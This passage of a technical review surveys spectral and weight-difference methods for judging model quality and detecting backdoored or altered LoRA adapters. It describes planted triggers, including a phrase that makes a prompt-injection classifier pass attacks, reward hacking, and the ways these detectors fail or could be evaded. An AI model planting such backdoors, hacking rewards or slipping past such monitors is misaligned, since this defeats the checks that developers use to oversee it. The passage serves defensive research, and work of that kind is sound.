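Here λ₁ to λₖ are the k eigenvalues in the tail and λ_min is the threshold where the tail begins. Suppose a tiny layer has the eigenvalues 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. With a threshold of 2, the tail is 3, 4 and 8. Dividing these by the threshold gives 1.5, 2 and 4. Their natural logarithms add up to 2.485, so α = 1 + 3/2.485 = 2.21, though other thresholds give different values.

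| Threshold | Eigenvalues in the tail | α |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4, 8 | 2.58 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 8 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 8 | 1.76 |

WeightWatcher automatically selects the threshold that minimizes the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the fitted curve and the actual eigenvalues.

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, interpret the result as follows.

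| α of a layer | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Above about 5 or 6 | Under-trained, still close to random |
| Between 2 and about 5 or 6 | Well trained, with 2 as the ideal |
| Below 2 | Over-fitted to the training data |

Under this interpretation, the tiny layer would be classed as well trained or over-fitted depending only on the threshold. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, so its α is usually less sensitive to the threshold.

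The upper boundary began as an observation about published models, and it varies between papers (some put it at 4). The lower boundary has more theory behind it. *SETOL* (2025), a "semi-empirical" theory that borrows from statistical physics, treats α = 2 as a critical point between ideal learning and overfitting. It describes values below 2 as very infrequent, but *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) found them in 10–20% of nearly 10,000 matrices from more than 50 pre-trained architectures, with another 70–80% between 2 and 4. Either many layers of respected models were overfitted, or an α below 2 is often harmless.

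### Correlation traps

WeightWatcher's other main test randomly shuffles the entries of a weight matrix. Shuffling keeps every number but destroys the arrangement, so the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix should fall within the Marchenko–Pastur range. If one of these eigenvalues lies above the range by more than chance variation would explain, it is called a correlation trap.

A few very large weights can cause a trap. Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix has entries with a standard deviation of 1, and one entry is changed to 50. Wherever shuffling moves that entry, X has an eigenvalue of at least 50²/100 = 25, far above the upper limit of about 4. A shift in the average of all the weights has a similar effect, since shuffling doesn't change the average. Traps therefore indicate unusual weight values, while α also depends on how training arranged the weights.

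### How well alpha tracks accuracy

The early evidence came from published models. Martin and Mahoney (2021) recount in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* that alpha-hat, which weights each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue, predicted trends in accuracy across hundreds of these models better than older measures did. But published models are mostly good, so Martin and Mahoney turned to about 150 image networks from a public contest, some of which performed poorly.

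Among networks of the same depth, a lower α went with higher accuracy, as the theory predicts. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the depths, the relationship reversed in one of the contest's two tasks, an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose two shallow networks have α values of 3 and 4 and accuracies of 80% and 78%, while two deep ones have α values of 5 and 6 and accuracies of 92% and 90%. At each depth, the network with the lower α is more accurate, yet across all four, a higher α tends to go with higher accuracy. Martin and Mahoney conclude that measures of shape and size complement each other, because α tracks accuracy when only the training settings vary, while the largest eigenvalue does better across large changes in architecture, such as depth. In their view, this helps explain why alpha-hat, which combines the two, works across a broad range of models.

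Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, had the same difficulty with model size. They trained 44 networks on small photographs and 44 on a table of numerical data, varying depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. Stable rank had a rank correlation with test accuracy of 0.73 on the photographs and 0.57 on the table. In heavy-tailed theory, a high stable rank is associated with weak self-regularisation, so the correlation should have been negative. Preen and Smith attribute the positive correlation to larger matrices naturally having a higher stable rank, which made stable rank mainly a proxy for the network's capacity. A measure that combines α with the size of the eigenvalues had a correlation with accuracy of −0.22 on one dataset and 0.44 on the other.

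Alpha did better at Preen and Smith's main task, finding networks that reveal whether a particular record was in their training data. It identified the networks most exposed to an attacker who rarely mistakes a record outside the training data for one inside it, with an AUC of 0.75 on the photographs and 0.74 on the table. The gap between training and test accuracy, the usual easy-to-compute indicator, had AUCs of 0.47 and 0.79. The result is promising for privacy checks, though it comes from only 44 networks per dataset and a single type of architecture. It also fits the idea that a low α accompanies memorisation.

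The shape of a matrix also affects α, because the Marchenko–Pastur range depends on the ratio of columns to rows. Hu, Goel and colleagues give the example of an image network's last layer, a 512 × 100 matrix, which can look under-trained only because it is so elongated. To correct for shape, they cut every matrix into overlapping blocks of the same proportions and pool the blocks' eigenvalues. When they used the corrected α to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of LLaMA-7B, the pruned model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 96.0 to 79.4. This shows that the correction helped with pruning, but it is only indirect evidence that the corrected α is better at identifying under-trained layers.

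Mason-Williams and colleagues question whether a power law is the right curve to fit. In GPT-2 Large, it fitted significantly better than an exponential curve in only 14 of 145 layers, and never better than a truncated power law. Most comparisons were inconclusive. Martin and Mahoney had already written that the exact form of the tail mattered less to them than its heaviness. That is a fair defence of α as a rough description, but it weakens the case for a sharp boundary at α = 2.

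Heavy tails can also come from the training method. In an experiment in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2022), the optimiser Adam produced a heavy tail where plain gradient descent produced a single large eigenvalue. *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026) proves that Adam leads to heavy tails in one idealised setting. Smaller batches, with fewer examples behind each update, also usually give heavier tails. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because the optimiser and batch size also affect how well a network learns. In the 2022 experiment, the Adam network had the lower test error, 0.087 against 0.108. But changing the optimiser or batch size can move α on its own, so the monitor's operator has to set a new normal range afterwards.

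### Replacing trained layers with random ones

The most direct challenge to α comes from an experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues, who trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, and the average α in every layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. The researchers then reset one layer at a time to the values it had before training. Resetting the fourth layer lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, but often pushed its α far outside the range for well-trained layers. Filling a layer with new random numbers reduced accuracy to chance, but the α values were distributed much as before, with some still around 5.

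Repeating the random replacement in four larger models gave rank correlations close to zero between a layer's α and the model's performance: 0.006 for the image network ResNet34, −0.036 for a vision transformer, −0.038 for GPT-2 and −0.134 for GPT-2 Large.

Ordinary training doesn't replace a finished layer with noise, so these results don't refute a correlation among normally trained models. A high α correctly indicated that a layer was close to random, but it couldn't show whether the model needed that layer. The replaced layers that scored around 5 are also a concern for anyone checking a file from an unknown source, because they would have passed inspection in a network that no longer worked.

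Another experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues suggests why. They split each matrix by SVD and trained only some of the parts. Training only the singular values gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 97.5% for training everything. Training only one set of singular vectors, with every singular value fixed at 1, came within about five percentage points of the full result. Most of what these networks learned was therefore in the singular vectors, which α and the norms don't measure. The spectrum of a weight difference has the same limitation.

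*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical justification for judging a model's quality from its weight spectrum. The paper uses a simplified model of training to derive a score that needs only the final layer's weights. Lower scores should mean better models. In its simplest form, the score depends on the ratio between the eigenvalues' arithmetic and geometric means. These means are 5 and 3 for eigenvalues of 1 and 9, and they are equal when the two eigenvalues are equal.

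The score had a rank correlation with accuracy of −0.71 across a large set of published image networks, −0.66 across six Pythia language models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. It failed for vision transformers and for networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off units) just before the final layer. With only six models, two unrelated rankings would reach a correlation of 0.77 in either direction about one time in ten. The models in each family also differ greatly in size, from 410 million to 12 billion weights for Pythia, so size is an obvious alternative explanation for the correlations within those families. To follow image networks during training, Wilson and colleagues had to set one constant using the epoch with the lowest test error, which a developer could not know in advance.

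Their work also doesn't support using α itself, because the simplest form of the score is best when all the eigenvalues are equal, which is the opposite of a heavy tail. It supports the claim that the spectrum carries information about quality, but doesn't establish which summary of the spectrum to use.

### Detecting late overfitting

Prakash and Martin tested WeightWatcher on networks they deliberately trained for far too long. They used a setting known for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but only much later begins to do well on new ones. They trained a small network on 1,000 images of digits for 10 million updates. Its test accuracy peaked after about 1 million updates and later fell to around 50% while its training accuracy stayed perfect, a late collapse they call anti-grokking.

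| Average over runs | 100,000 updates (before grokking) | 1 million updates (near the peak) | 10 million updates (after the collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α of the two layers | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Traps in the first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps in the second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Training accuracy could not distinguish the three stages, and the total weight norm was not a clear guide either. A small amount of weight decay reduced the number of traps and the loss of accuracy. Alpha fell below 2 only just after the large drop in accuracy, so it was more useful for confirming the collapse than for predicting it.

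*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) extended the work to a GPT-2-type transformer and reported further results for a small transformer that learned modular addition. In the small transformer, test accuracy averaged 97% at its peak and 68% after the collapse, while the average number of traps per matrix rose from 0 to 4.9. Traps appeared at the same stage in the GPT-2-type model. But in the addition task, α typically rose during the collapse, so checking only for values below 2 would have missed it.

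Traps are thus the more consistent signal, with some caveats. The workshop version of the digit study, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), lists one trap in each layer at peak accuracy, whereas both 2026 papers list none. If the earlier count is right, an alarm triggered by any trap would have gone off when the network was at its most accurate. Traps also differ in their effects. When Prakash and Martin replaced individual traps with random vectors, accuracy usually fell further or hardly changed, which suggests that the network depended on some of them. To identify the important traps, they fed random inputs to the model and measured how much each replacement changed its outputs, a check that needs no test data but does require running the model.

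They also found many traps, and an unusual number of layers with α below 2, in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They treat this only as a reason for further testing. We can't estimate a false positive rate from these experiments because they don't include a set of healthy large models in which to count traps. A developer could start building such a set by recording the traps in each model version that passes the usual tests.

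### Networks that stop learning

A model trained on one task after another can gradually lose its ability to learn new ones, even if it still performs the current task well. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It matters for products such as Composer, whose developer expects every round of training to improve the model.

Neither weight norm nor the rank of the learned features reliably indicated a loss of plasticity in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025). Growing weights could reduce plasticity, because a step of a given length changes large weights by a smaller proportion. But a standard network's weight norm rose in all five of the paper's series of tasks, although the network lost plasticity in only three. The norm also rose steadily in a purely linear network that kept its plasticity throughout. Feature rank falls when features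 become redundant, but the design with the highest rank in every series still lost much of its plasticity in one of them.

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to most eigenvalues of the Hessian collapsing towards zero. The Hessian is a matrix that describes how the loss curves as the weights change, so after the collapse the loss is nearly flat in most directions and training has little to guide it. The study found that several existing remedies prevent this collapse. But the Hessian depends on the training examples as well as the weights, so it can't be calculated from a checkpoint alone.

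Intervening on the singular values of the weights may still be useful. *SingularClip* (2026) limits them during training to preserve plasticity. However, neither a large norm nor a low rank is a dependable warning sign. A developer can measure plasticity more directly by training copies of the current model and an older version on the same new task and comparing how quickly they learn it.

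## Classifying a fine-tuning update by the shape of its weight difference

An operator who also has the base model can study the weight difference ΔW on its own. The usual approach is to reduce ΔW to a few numbers and train a simple statistical model on labelled examples to identify harmful updates from those numbers. In published tests, this approach has separated harmful from harmless updates perfectly, barely beaten guessing, and ranked cases in exactly the wrong order. These different results sometimes came from very similar measurements.

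### From a weight difference to a score

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe the whole procedure for LoRA adapters. They start by computing BA for each matrix they want to examine. (Many different pairs of B and A have the same product, so measuring the product avoids an ambiguity.) The result may have thousands of rows and columns, but an adapter of rank r has at most r nonzero singular values, and a standard shortcut finds them cheaply. It factors B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and each R has only r rows and r columns. Then

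ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

Multiplying by the Q matrices leaves the nonzero singular values unchanged, so for a rank-16 adapter we only need to decompose the 16 × 16 matrix in the brackets.

The next step is to compute five features of each matrix. The largest singular value σ₁ and the Frobenius norm measure size. Concentration and entropy measure how evenly the update is spread over its directions:

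concentration = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

For the update with 4 and 3 on its diagonal, p₁ is 4/7 and p₂ is 3/7. Its concentration is 0.57 and its entropy is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two singular values. The update with 5 and 0 has a concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0. Doubling either update changes neither measure. With more than two singular values, updates with the same concentration can have different entropies. For example, singular values of 6, 4 and 0 give a concentration of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.67, while 6, 2 and 2 give the same concentration but an entropy of 0.95.

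The fifth feature, kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance. It is about 3 for numbers drawn from a bell curve and about 98 for a hundred entries if 99 are equal and one differs. Kurtosis depends on the individual entries, so two updates with the same singular values can have different kurtosis.

Paul adds the cosine between each leading output direction u of the adapter and that of an average healthy adapter, because none of these other features is designed to show which way an update points. This cosine is 0 between the diagonal updates (5, 0) and (0, 5). Flipping the signs of u and v together leaves the matrix unchanged, so a cosine of −1 can mean the same as a cosine of 1, and the absolute value is safer to use.

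A logistic regression then combines the features into one score. It first standardises each feature by subtracting its average over the training adapters and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives z₁, z₂ and so on. The score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b))

and training chooses the coefficients w and b so that harmful adapters score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. Suppose a detector uses only concentration, with a coefficient of 2, and entropy, with a coefficient of −1, and b is −1. An adapter with average values for both scores 0.27. One with a concentration 1.5 standard deviations above average and an entropy one standard deviation below it scores 0.95.

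Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set the threshold using labelled adapters held out from fitting. If all the harmful adapters score above all the harmless ones, they put the threshold a quarter of the way from the highest harmless score to the lowest harmful score. If those scores were 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold would be 0.35. If the groups overlap, they choose the threshold with the largest difference between the share of harmful adapters caught and the share of harmless adapters flagged. In the earlier example with nine updates, that difference is 60 percentage points at a threshold of 2.5 and 55 at 5, so 2.5 is better under this rule. The rule gives missed backdoors and false alarms equal weight, which an operator may not want.

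### Backdoored adapters in three model families

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a separate detector for each of three small language models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They examined only the four attention matrices in the 21st layer. Attention lets a model draw on earlier words in a text. The query and key matrices determine which earlier words count, the value matrix determines what information comes from them, and the output matrix passes that information on. They computed five features for each matrix, which gives 20 numbers per adapter.

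For each model, the calibration set had 400 harmless adapters, trained on eight public datasets, and 100 backdoored ones. The trigger was either the rare string "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and it appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. The test set had 50 new harmless adapters and 50 new backdoored ones. All three detectors classified all 100 correctly, but with only 50 harmless adapters in the test, the actual false positive rate could still be several percent.

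No single feature could have done this reliably in all three families. The table lists each feature's AUC on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four matrices.

| Feature | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

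A reversed ordering counts as equally good in these figures, because the backdoored adapters could have higher values of a feature in one model and lower values in another. This makes a fixed rule such as "high concentration means a backdoor" risky. The size features are the weakest, which fits the method's premise that a backdoor links a simple trigger to a simple response and so needs only a few directions.

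In Llama, the researchers could sometimes read the hidden response from the weights. They listed the vocabulary words that the output matrix's leading direction most favoured and looked for words beginning with "HACK", which belonged to the planted response. When 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, such a word ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, the top 20 usually contained no such word. The detector still caught these weaker backdoors, so the shape of the update was a more sensitive sign of a backdoor than the words that could be read from it.

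The test was easier than checking uploads to a platform. Its backdoored adapters used the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the calibration set, and its harmless adapters came from four of the calibration set's eight datasets. It therefore shows that the detectors can recognise new adapters made in much the same way as the calibration adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. They leave open how well it would work against an attacker who does know and tries to spread the malicious update over more directions or matrices.

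### The same statistic on a larger model

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, looked for backdoors in adapters that each taught a Qwen 2.5 model to label a user's message as harmless or as a prompt injection, an attempt to slip the model hidden instructions. With a poisoned adapter, the model labeled an attack harmless if "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" came before it. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones was enough to make the phrase work every time, and accuracy on ordinary messages stayed around 95%.

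For each of an adapter's 196 matrices, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of BA by the square root of the number of entries to make matrices of different shapes comparable. The standard deviation of these 196 values measures how unevenly training changed the matrices. It was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones, giving an AUC of 1.00. Lelle tried 19 statistics, but this result is unlikely to be luck. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would place all four clean adapters at the same end of the ranking only about once in 23,000 tries.

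Lelle then repeated the experiment on the version with 7 billion weights. The values of the statistic in this table are in millionths.

| | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Range in clean adapters | 102.4–105.2 | 57.8–63.2 |
| Range in poisoned adapters | 106.2–111.9 | 57.3–64.2 |
| Average rise from poisoning | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
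| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

On the larger model, the random seed affected the score more than poisoning did. All the adapters trained with one of the seeds, clean or poisoned, scored between 57.3 and 60.0, while the other two seeds used for poisoned adapters gave scores from 61.4 to 64.2. None of the other statistics detected poisoning much better. The best had an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold with no false alarms.

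Some of those 19 were trained on only three or five poisoned examples and barely had a working backdoor, so missing them would matter little. But with 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked 96% of the time in the larger model, and the statistic's average was still the same as in the clean adapters. The backdoor was harder to install in the smaller model, where the same 15 examples made it work only 31% of the time.

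On a third model, Llama 3.2 1B, the statistic was again close to useless, with an AUC of 0.56, while the average norm separated the two groups perfectly. The perfect score is weak evidence, because Lelle again chose among many statistics and the comparison had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. With so few adapters, an irrelevant statistic would separate the groups perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

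In Lelle's tests on the 1.5-billion-weight model, the concentration features were close to guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, and the norms worked best. This also seems to contradict the results of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. Lelle summarised 196 matrices across all layers, so averaging could hide a sharp change in one layer. Those matrices also included the feed-forward blocks, which process each word's activations separately, and the poison enlarged updates there more than in the attention matrices.

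The matrices that changed most were not the ones the backdoor depended on most, so ranking matrices by the size of their change would have misled an investigator. Lelle ran one poisoned adapter on triggered messages and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the feed-forward matrix that had grown most, by 2.9%, cut the backdoor's success rate from 73% to 10% at best. Replacing those of the feed-forward block's final matrix, which had grown by only 1.9%, cut it to 3% at best.

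### Identifying the training objective

Paul studied 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and wrote down the hypotheses and success criteria before making the adapters, which makes it harder afterwards to choose an analysis that favors the results.

| Group | How Paul made the adapters | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Imitating the better answers in a preference dataset | 10 |
| Less harmless | DPO with the harmlessness preferences reversed | 8 |
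| Less helpful | DPO with the helpfulness preferences reversed | 6 |
| Less inclined to refuse | Steering directions written into the adapter | 6 |
| Sycophantic | Steering directions written into the adapter | 4 |
| From an earlier pilot | DPO | 4 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Steering normally adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. Paul instead wrote such directions into the adapter's matrices, without training.

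A logistic regression on size, shape and direction features distinguished healthy from altered adapters with an AUC of 1.00, and achieved the same AUC on all six pairings of the first four groups. The most informative pairing is between the less harmless and less helpful adapters, because Paul made both using DPO with the same settings, and only the reversed preferences differed. But that test had only five adapters, and the other tests had two to five per group. Within the less harmless and less helpful groups, the adapters shared a seed and differed mainly in the number of training steps, so a test adapter could closely resemble one in the training set.

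On average, the coefficients of direction features were about 30 times larger than those of size features and 10 times larger than those of shape features. In a principal component analysis of the DPO adapters' full weight differences, the main axis of variation separated the two objectives perfectly and was unrelated to the number of training steps. Paul had expected the main axis to reflect the amount of training. In a small pilot, size features alone had an AUC of 0.275 for telling the objectives apart, so they indicated how long a model had been trained but not which objective it had been trained on.

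The comparison between healthy and altered adapters is harder to interpret. The healthy adapters came from imitation and most of the altered ones from DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method instead of the harm. A classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters failed on adapters made by steering. Its AUC was 0.00, and it gave every steered adapter a lower drift score than every DPO adapter. However, the steered adapters were broken and made the model repeat itself incoherently. The result is a clear reason not to trust a low score for an unfamiliar kind of adapter, but it doesn't show how the classifier would perform on working adapters made by a different method.

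Paul also measured how often the models complied with 330 harmful requests. The healthy adapters complied with 11.2% of them, the less helpful ones with 15.3% and the less harmless ones with 26.6%. Across these 24 adapters, the classifier's drift score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. Nearly all the scores were close to either 0.001 or 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the healthy and altered groups. The score can't replace a behavioural test, because the less helpful adapters also scored close to 0.999 even though they were only slightly more compliant than the healthy ones.

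Among the less harmless adapters, the Frobenius norm had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with harmful compliance, and the number of training steps had nearly the same correlation, 0.986. A developer who knows the step count would therefore gain little from the norm, but the norm might help a platform that receives an adapter without its training history.

Bao and colleagues later tested spectral statistics based on Paul's on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. When the harmful and benign updates came from the same training recipe, the statistics had an average AUC of 0.64, and the Frobenius norm alone had 0.71. In a stricter comparison, the updates in each pair came from the same prompts in the same order and differed only in whether the model learned to comply with the harmful prompts or refuse them. The spectral statistics reached 0.68 and the norm 0.74. A method that compared the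 full updates with reference updates reached 0.99, which shows that the summary statistics had discarded most of the relevant information in the weights.

### Why a detector fails outside its recipe

When every adapter is trained with the same recipe, the poisoning or the objective may be the only systematic difference between the groups, so a shift of a few percent in a measurement can separate them perfectly. Changing the training recipe often shifts the same measurements much more.

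Rank is the simplest case. Lelle's statistic separated clean from poisoned adapters on the 1.5-billion-weight model at ranks 8, 16 and 32. But going from rank 16 to rank 32 raised the statistic for clean adapters about five times as much as poisoning did at rank 16. The threshold for rank 16 therefore missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An adapter's settings file normally gives its rank, so an operator can keep a separate threshold for each rank.

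The seed is harder to correct for, since an outsider rarely knows it. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B on one set of worked mathematics problems. With the same seed, imitating all the solutions and imitating only the correct ones gave nearly identical updates, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. When they used the same training method with two different seeds, the similarity was only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate.

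LoRA's starting point explains most of this. B starts at zero and A starts with random numbers. If G is the gradient for the full matrix and η the learning rate, the first step of plain gradient descent gives

ΔW = −η G AᵀA

The gradient determines the output directions, which are much the same for every seed. But the update can respond only to input directions that A covers, and each seed gives a different A. Nikolich and colleagues observed this pattern in finished adapters, where the leading output directions had a cosine of 0.99 across seeds and the leading input directions only 0.07. The two adapters still worked equally well, and so did mixtures of them.

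When seeds vary, a monitor should therefore rely more on output directions than on the full update. Paul's direction features already use output directions, but the principal component analysis used full updates from DPO runs that shared a seed, so its clean separation may not hold when seeds differ. In image generators, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* reports that the leading output direction identifies an adapter's subject even after someone rescales the adapter, adds noise or stores it at lower precision. Those changes would affect a threshold based on the update's size much more.

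The learning rate affects the direction of a fine-tuning update as well as its size. In Nikolich and colleagues' experiment, increasing the learning rate tenfold only tripled the update's norm, but the new update had a cosine similarity of about 0.55 with the original. Rescaling the weight difference therefore can't fully correct for a different learning rate.

The measurements also depend on the base model and the layer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the average features of 2,104 adapters and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.32 between adapters for the same model and −0.15 between adapters for different models. The base model affected the measurements more than the backdoor did. When they varied the layer, a combined measure of separability, scaled from 0 to 1, was 0.07 at layer 9 and 0.79 at layer 21. When they varied the rank at layer 21, it ranged only from 0.61 to 0.79.

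Updates from different training methods can differ even more. In Nikolich and colleagues' experiment, a DPO update was almost perpendicular to an imitation update for the same mathematics problems, with a cosine of about 0.06. DPO also used a smaller learning rate and far fewer examples, so the loss function may not be the only cause. Still, such a large difference between two harmless updates makes it more likely that Paul's classifier distinguished healthy from altered adapters partly by their training method.

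Paul suggests a separate classifier for each known training method, plus an anomaly detector for unknown ones. Lelle suggests comparing each adapter with clean adapters trained with several seeds on the same base model. A developer checking its own updates could realistically do either, since it knows the training recipe, can train clean adapters for comparison, and can even keep the seed fixed. A platform that accepts adapters from strangers has to infer the recipe first, and an attacker can choose an unusual one.

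### How reinforcement learning changes the weights

Most of these detectors were trained on weight differences from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers, or from DPO. Cursor updates Composer with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Reinforcement learning changes the weights differently from supervised fine-tuning.

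The most visible difference is how many weights change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning, which the paper takes to include DPO, left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all the matrices, and its updates had nearly full rank. A sparse update can have a high rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix alters 0.1% of its weights, but the update has rank 1,000.

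Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a stricter definition of "unchanged". They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. They also showed that rounding exaggerates the effect. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.003 therefore changes a stored weight of 0.01 but not a stored weight of 1. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough that updates were no longer lost to rounding, most of the sparsity disappeared.

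A count of unchanged weights thus depends on the storage format and learning rate as well as the training method. A monitor that compares two bfloat16 files may miss many small changes that the training software still holds at higher precision. A developer can avoid this by giving the monitor the high-precision weights. The count is also of little use for LoRA adapters, because the product BA usually changes every entry of a matrix at least slightly.

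The location of the changed weights is also a poor guide to what the model learned, because it depends heavily on the base model. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer they examined closely, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 58%, compared with about 43% expected by chance. Rotating or reordering parts of a layer before training, without changing the model's outputs, reduced the overlap to chance level. A monitor that used location to identify the training objective could therefore mistake two unrelated runs for similar ones.

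Reinforcement learning also barely alters the singular values of the weight matrices, but the evidence on whether supervised fine-tuning does is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found almost identical singular values before and after reinforcement learning, and much larger shifts after supervised fine-tuning. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that both kinds of training left the singular values largely intact and rotated the singular vectors in nearly the same way.

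*ISO* (2026) tested how much those small shifts matter. Restoring the base model's singular values after reinforcement learning preserved most of the improvement. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, training only the singular vectors worked well, while training only the singular values achieved little. As in the small networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained, most of the learning was therefore in the singular vectors, which α doesn't measure.

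The weight difference can be large even when the weight matrix's singular values stay the same. Suppose training replaces a matrix that turns (x, y) into (4x, 3y) with one that turns it into (3y, 4x). The singular values are 4 and 3 before and after, but the Frobenius norm of the weight difference is about 7.07, larger than the original matrix's norm of 5.

*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that the first singular value of this difference is typically notably large, the next few fall quickly, and the rest decline in almost a straight line. RLVR is reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only the piece of each weight difference that corresponds to the first singular value, scaled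 it up to the size of the whole, and found that it accounted for most of the gain in reasoning. The remaining pieces make up much of the update's size, so a large update is again not necessarily an important one.

This pattern could cause false alarms. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tracked the largest singular value's share of the total during ordinary reinforcement learning. This is the same concentration measure that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use to find backdoors. The share rose early in training, and with LoRA it reached higher levels and kept rising. A detector that associates high concentration with backdoors might therefore flag a harmless adapter simply because it was trained with reinforcement learning. Neither study tested this, but anyone with such a detector could run it on harmless adapters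 trained that way.

Size thresholds could also fail in the opposite way, by missing small updates. In Nikolich and colleagues' experiment, a reinforcement learning update had about a tenth of the norm of the imitation update and was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of 0.025. A size alarm calibrated on supervised fine-tuning would probably miss an update that small. However, the reinforcement learning run was shorter and barely changed accuracy on school-level mathematics problems, so part of the difference may come from how little the model had changed. A related method that learned from a fixed set of answers produced an update with a cosine of about 0.74 to the imitation update, which suggests that learning from newly generated answers, more than the use of rewards, turned the reinforcement learning update away from the imitation direction.

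The direction of successive updates may be more useful for monitoring reinforcement learning. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared clean training with training that led to reward hacking, where the model learns to earn rewards without doing the intended task. The main update directions drifted consistently further in the reward-hacking model. For a developer in Cursor's position, reward hacking is closer to the actual risk than a planted backdoor. Before using the drift as an alarm, the developer would need to know how far the directions move in healthy runs when the tasks or the learning rate change.

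## Using the main directions of an update to flag inputs

The classifiers in the previous section judge a whole update, and most of them need examples of harmful updates to learn from. WeightWatch, the monitor by Zhong and Raghunathan that takes its directions from the weight difference but its alarms from the running model's activations, needs no such examples. (It is unrelated to the WeightWatcher tool.)

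### From a weight difference to an alarm

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, every token of the text has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which changes from layer to layer. Each layer adds to it twice, once after its attention step and once after its feed-forward block. The last matrix in each of these steps produces the numbers that the layer adds. WeightWatch examines only these two matrices, the attention output matrix and the feed-forward block's down-projection matrix, in five steps:

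1. Calculate ΔW for each matrix.
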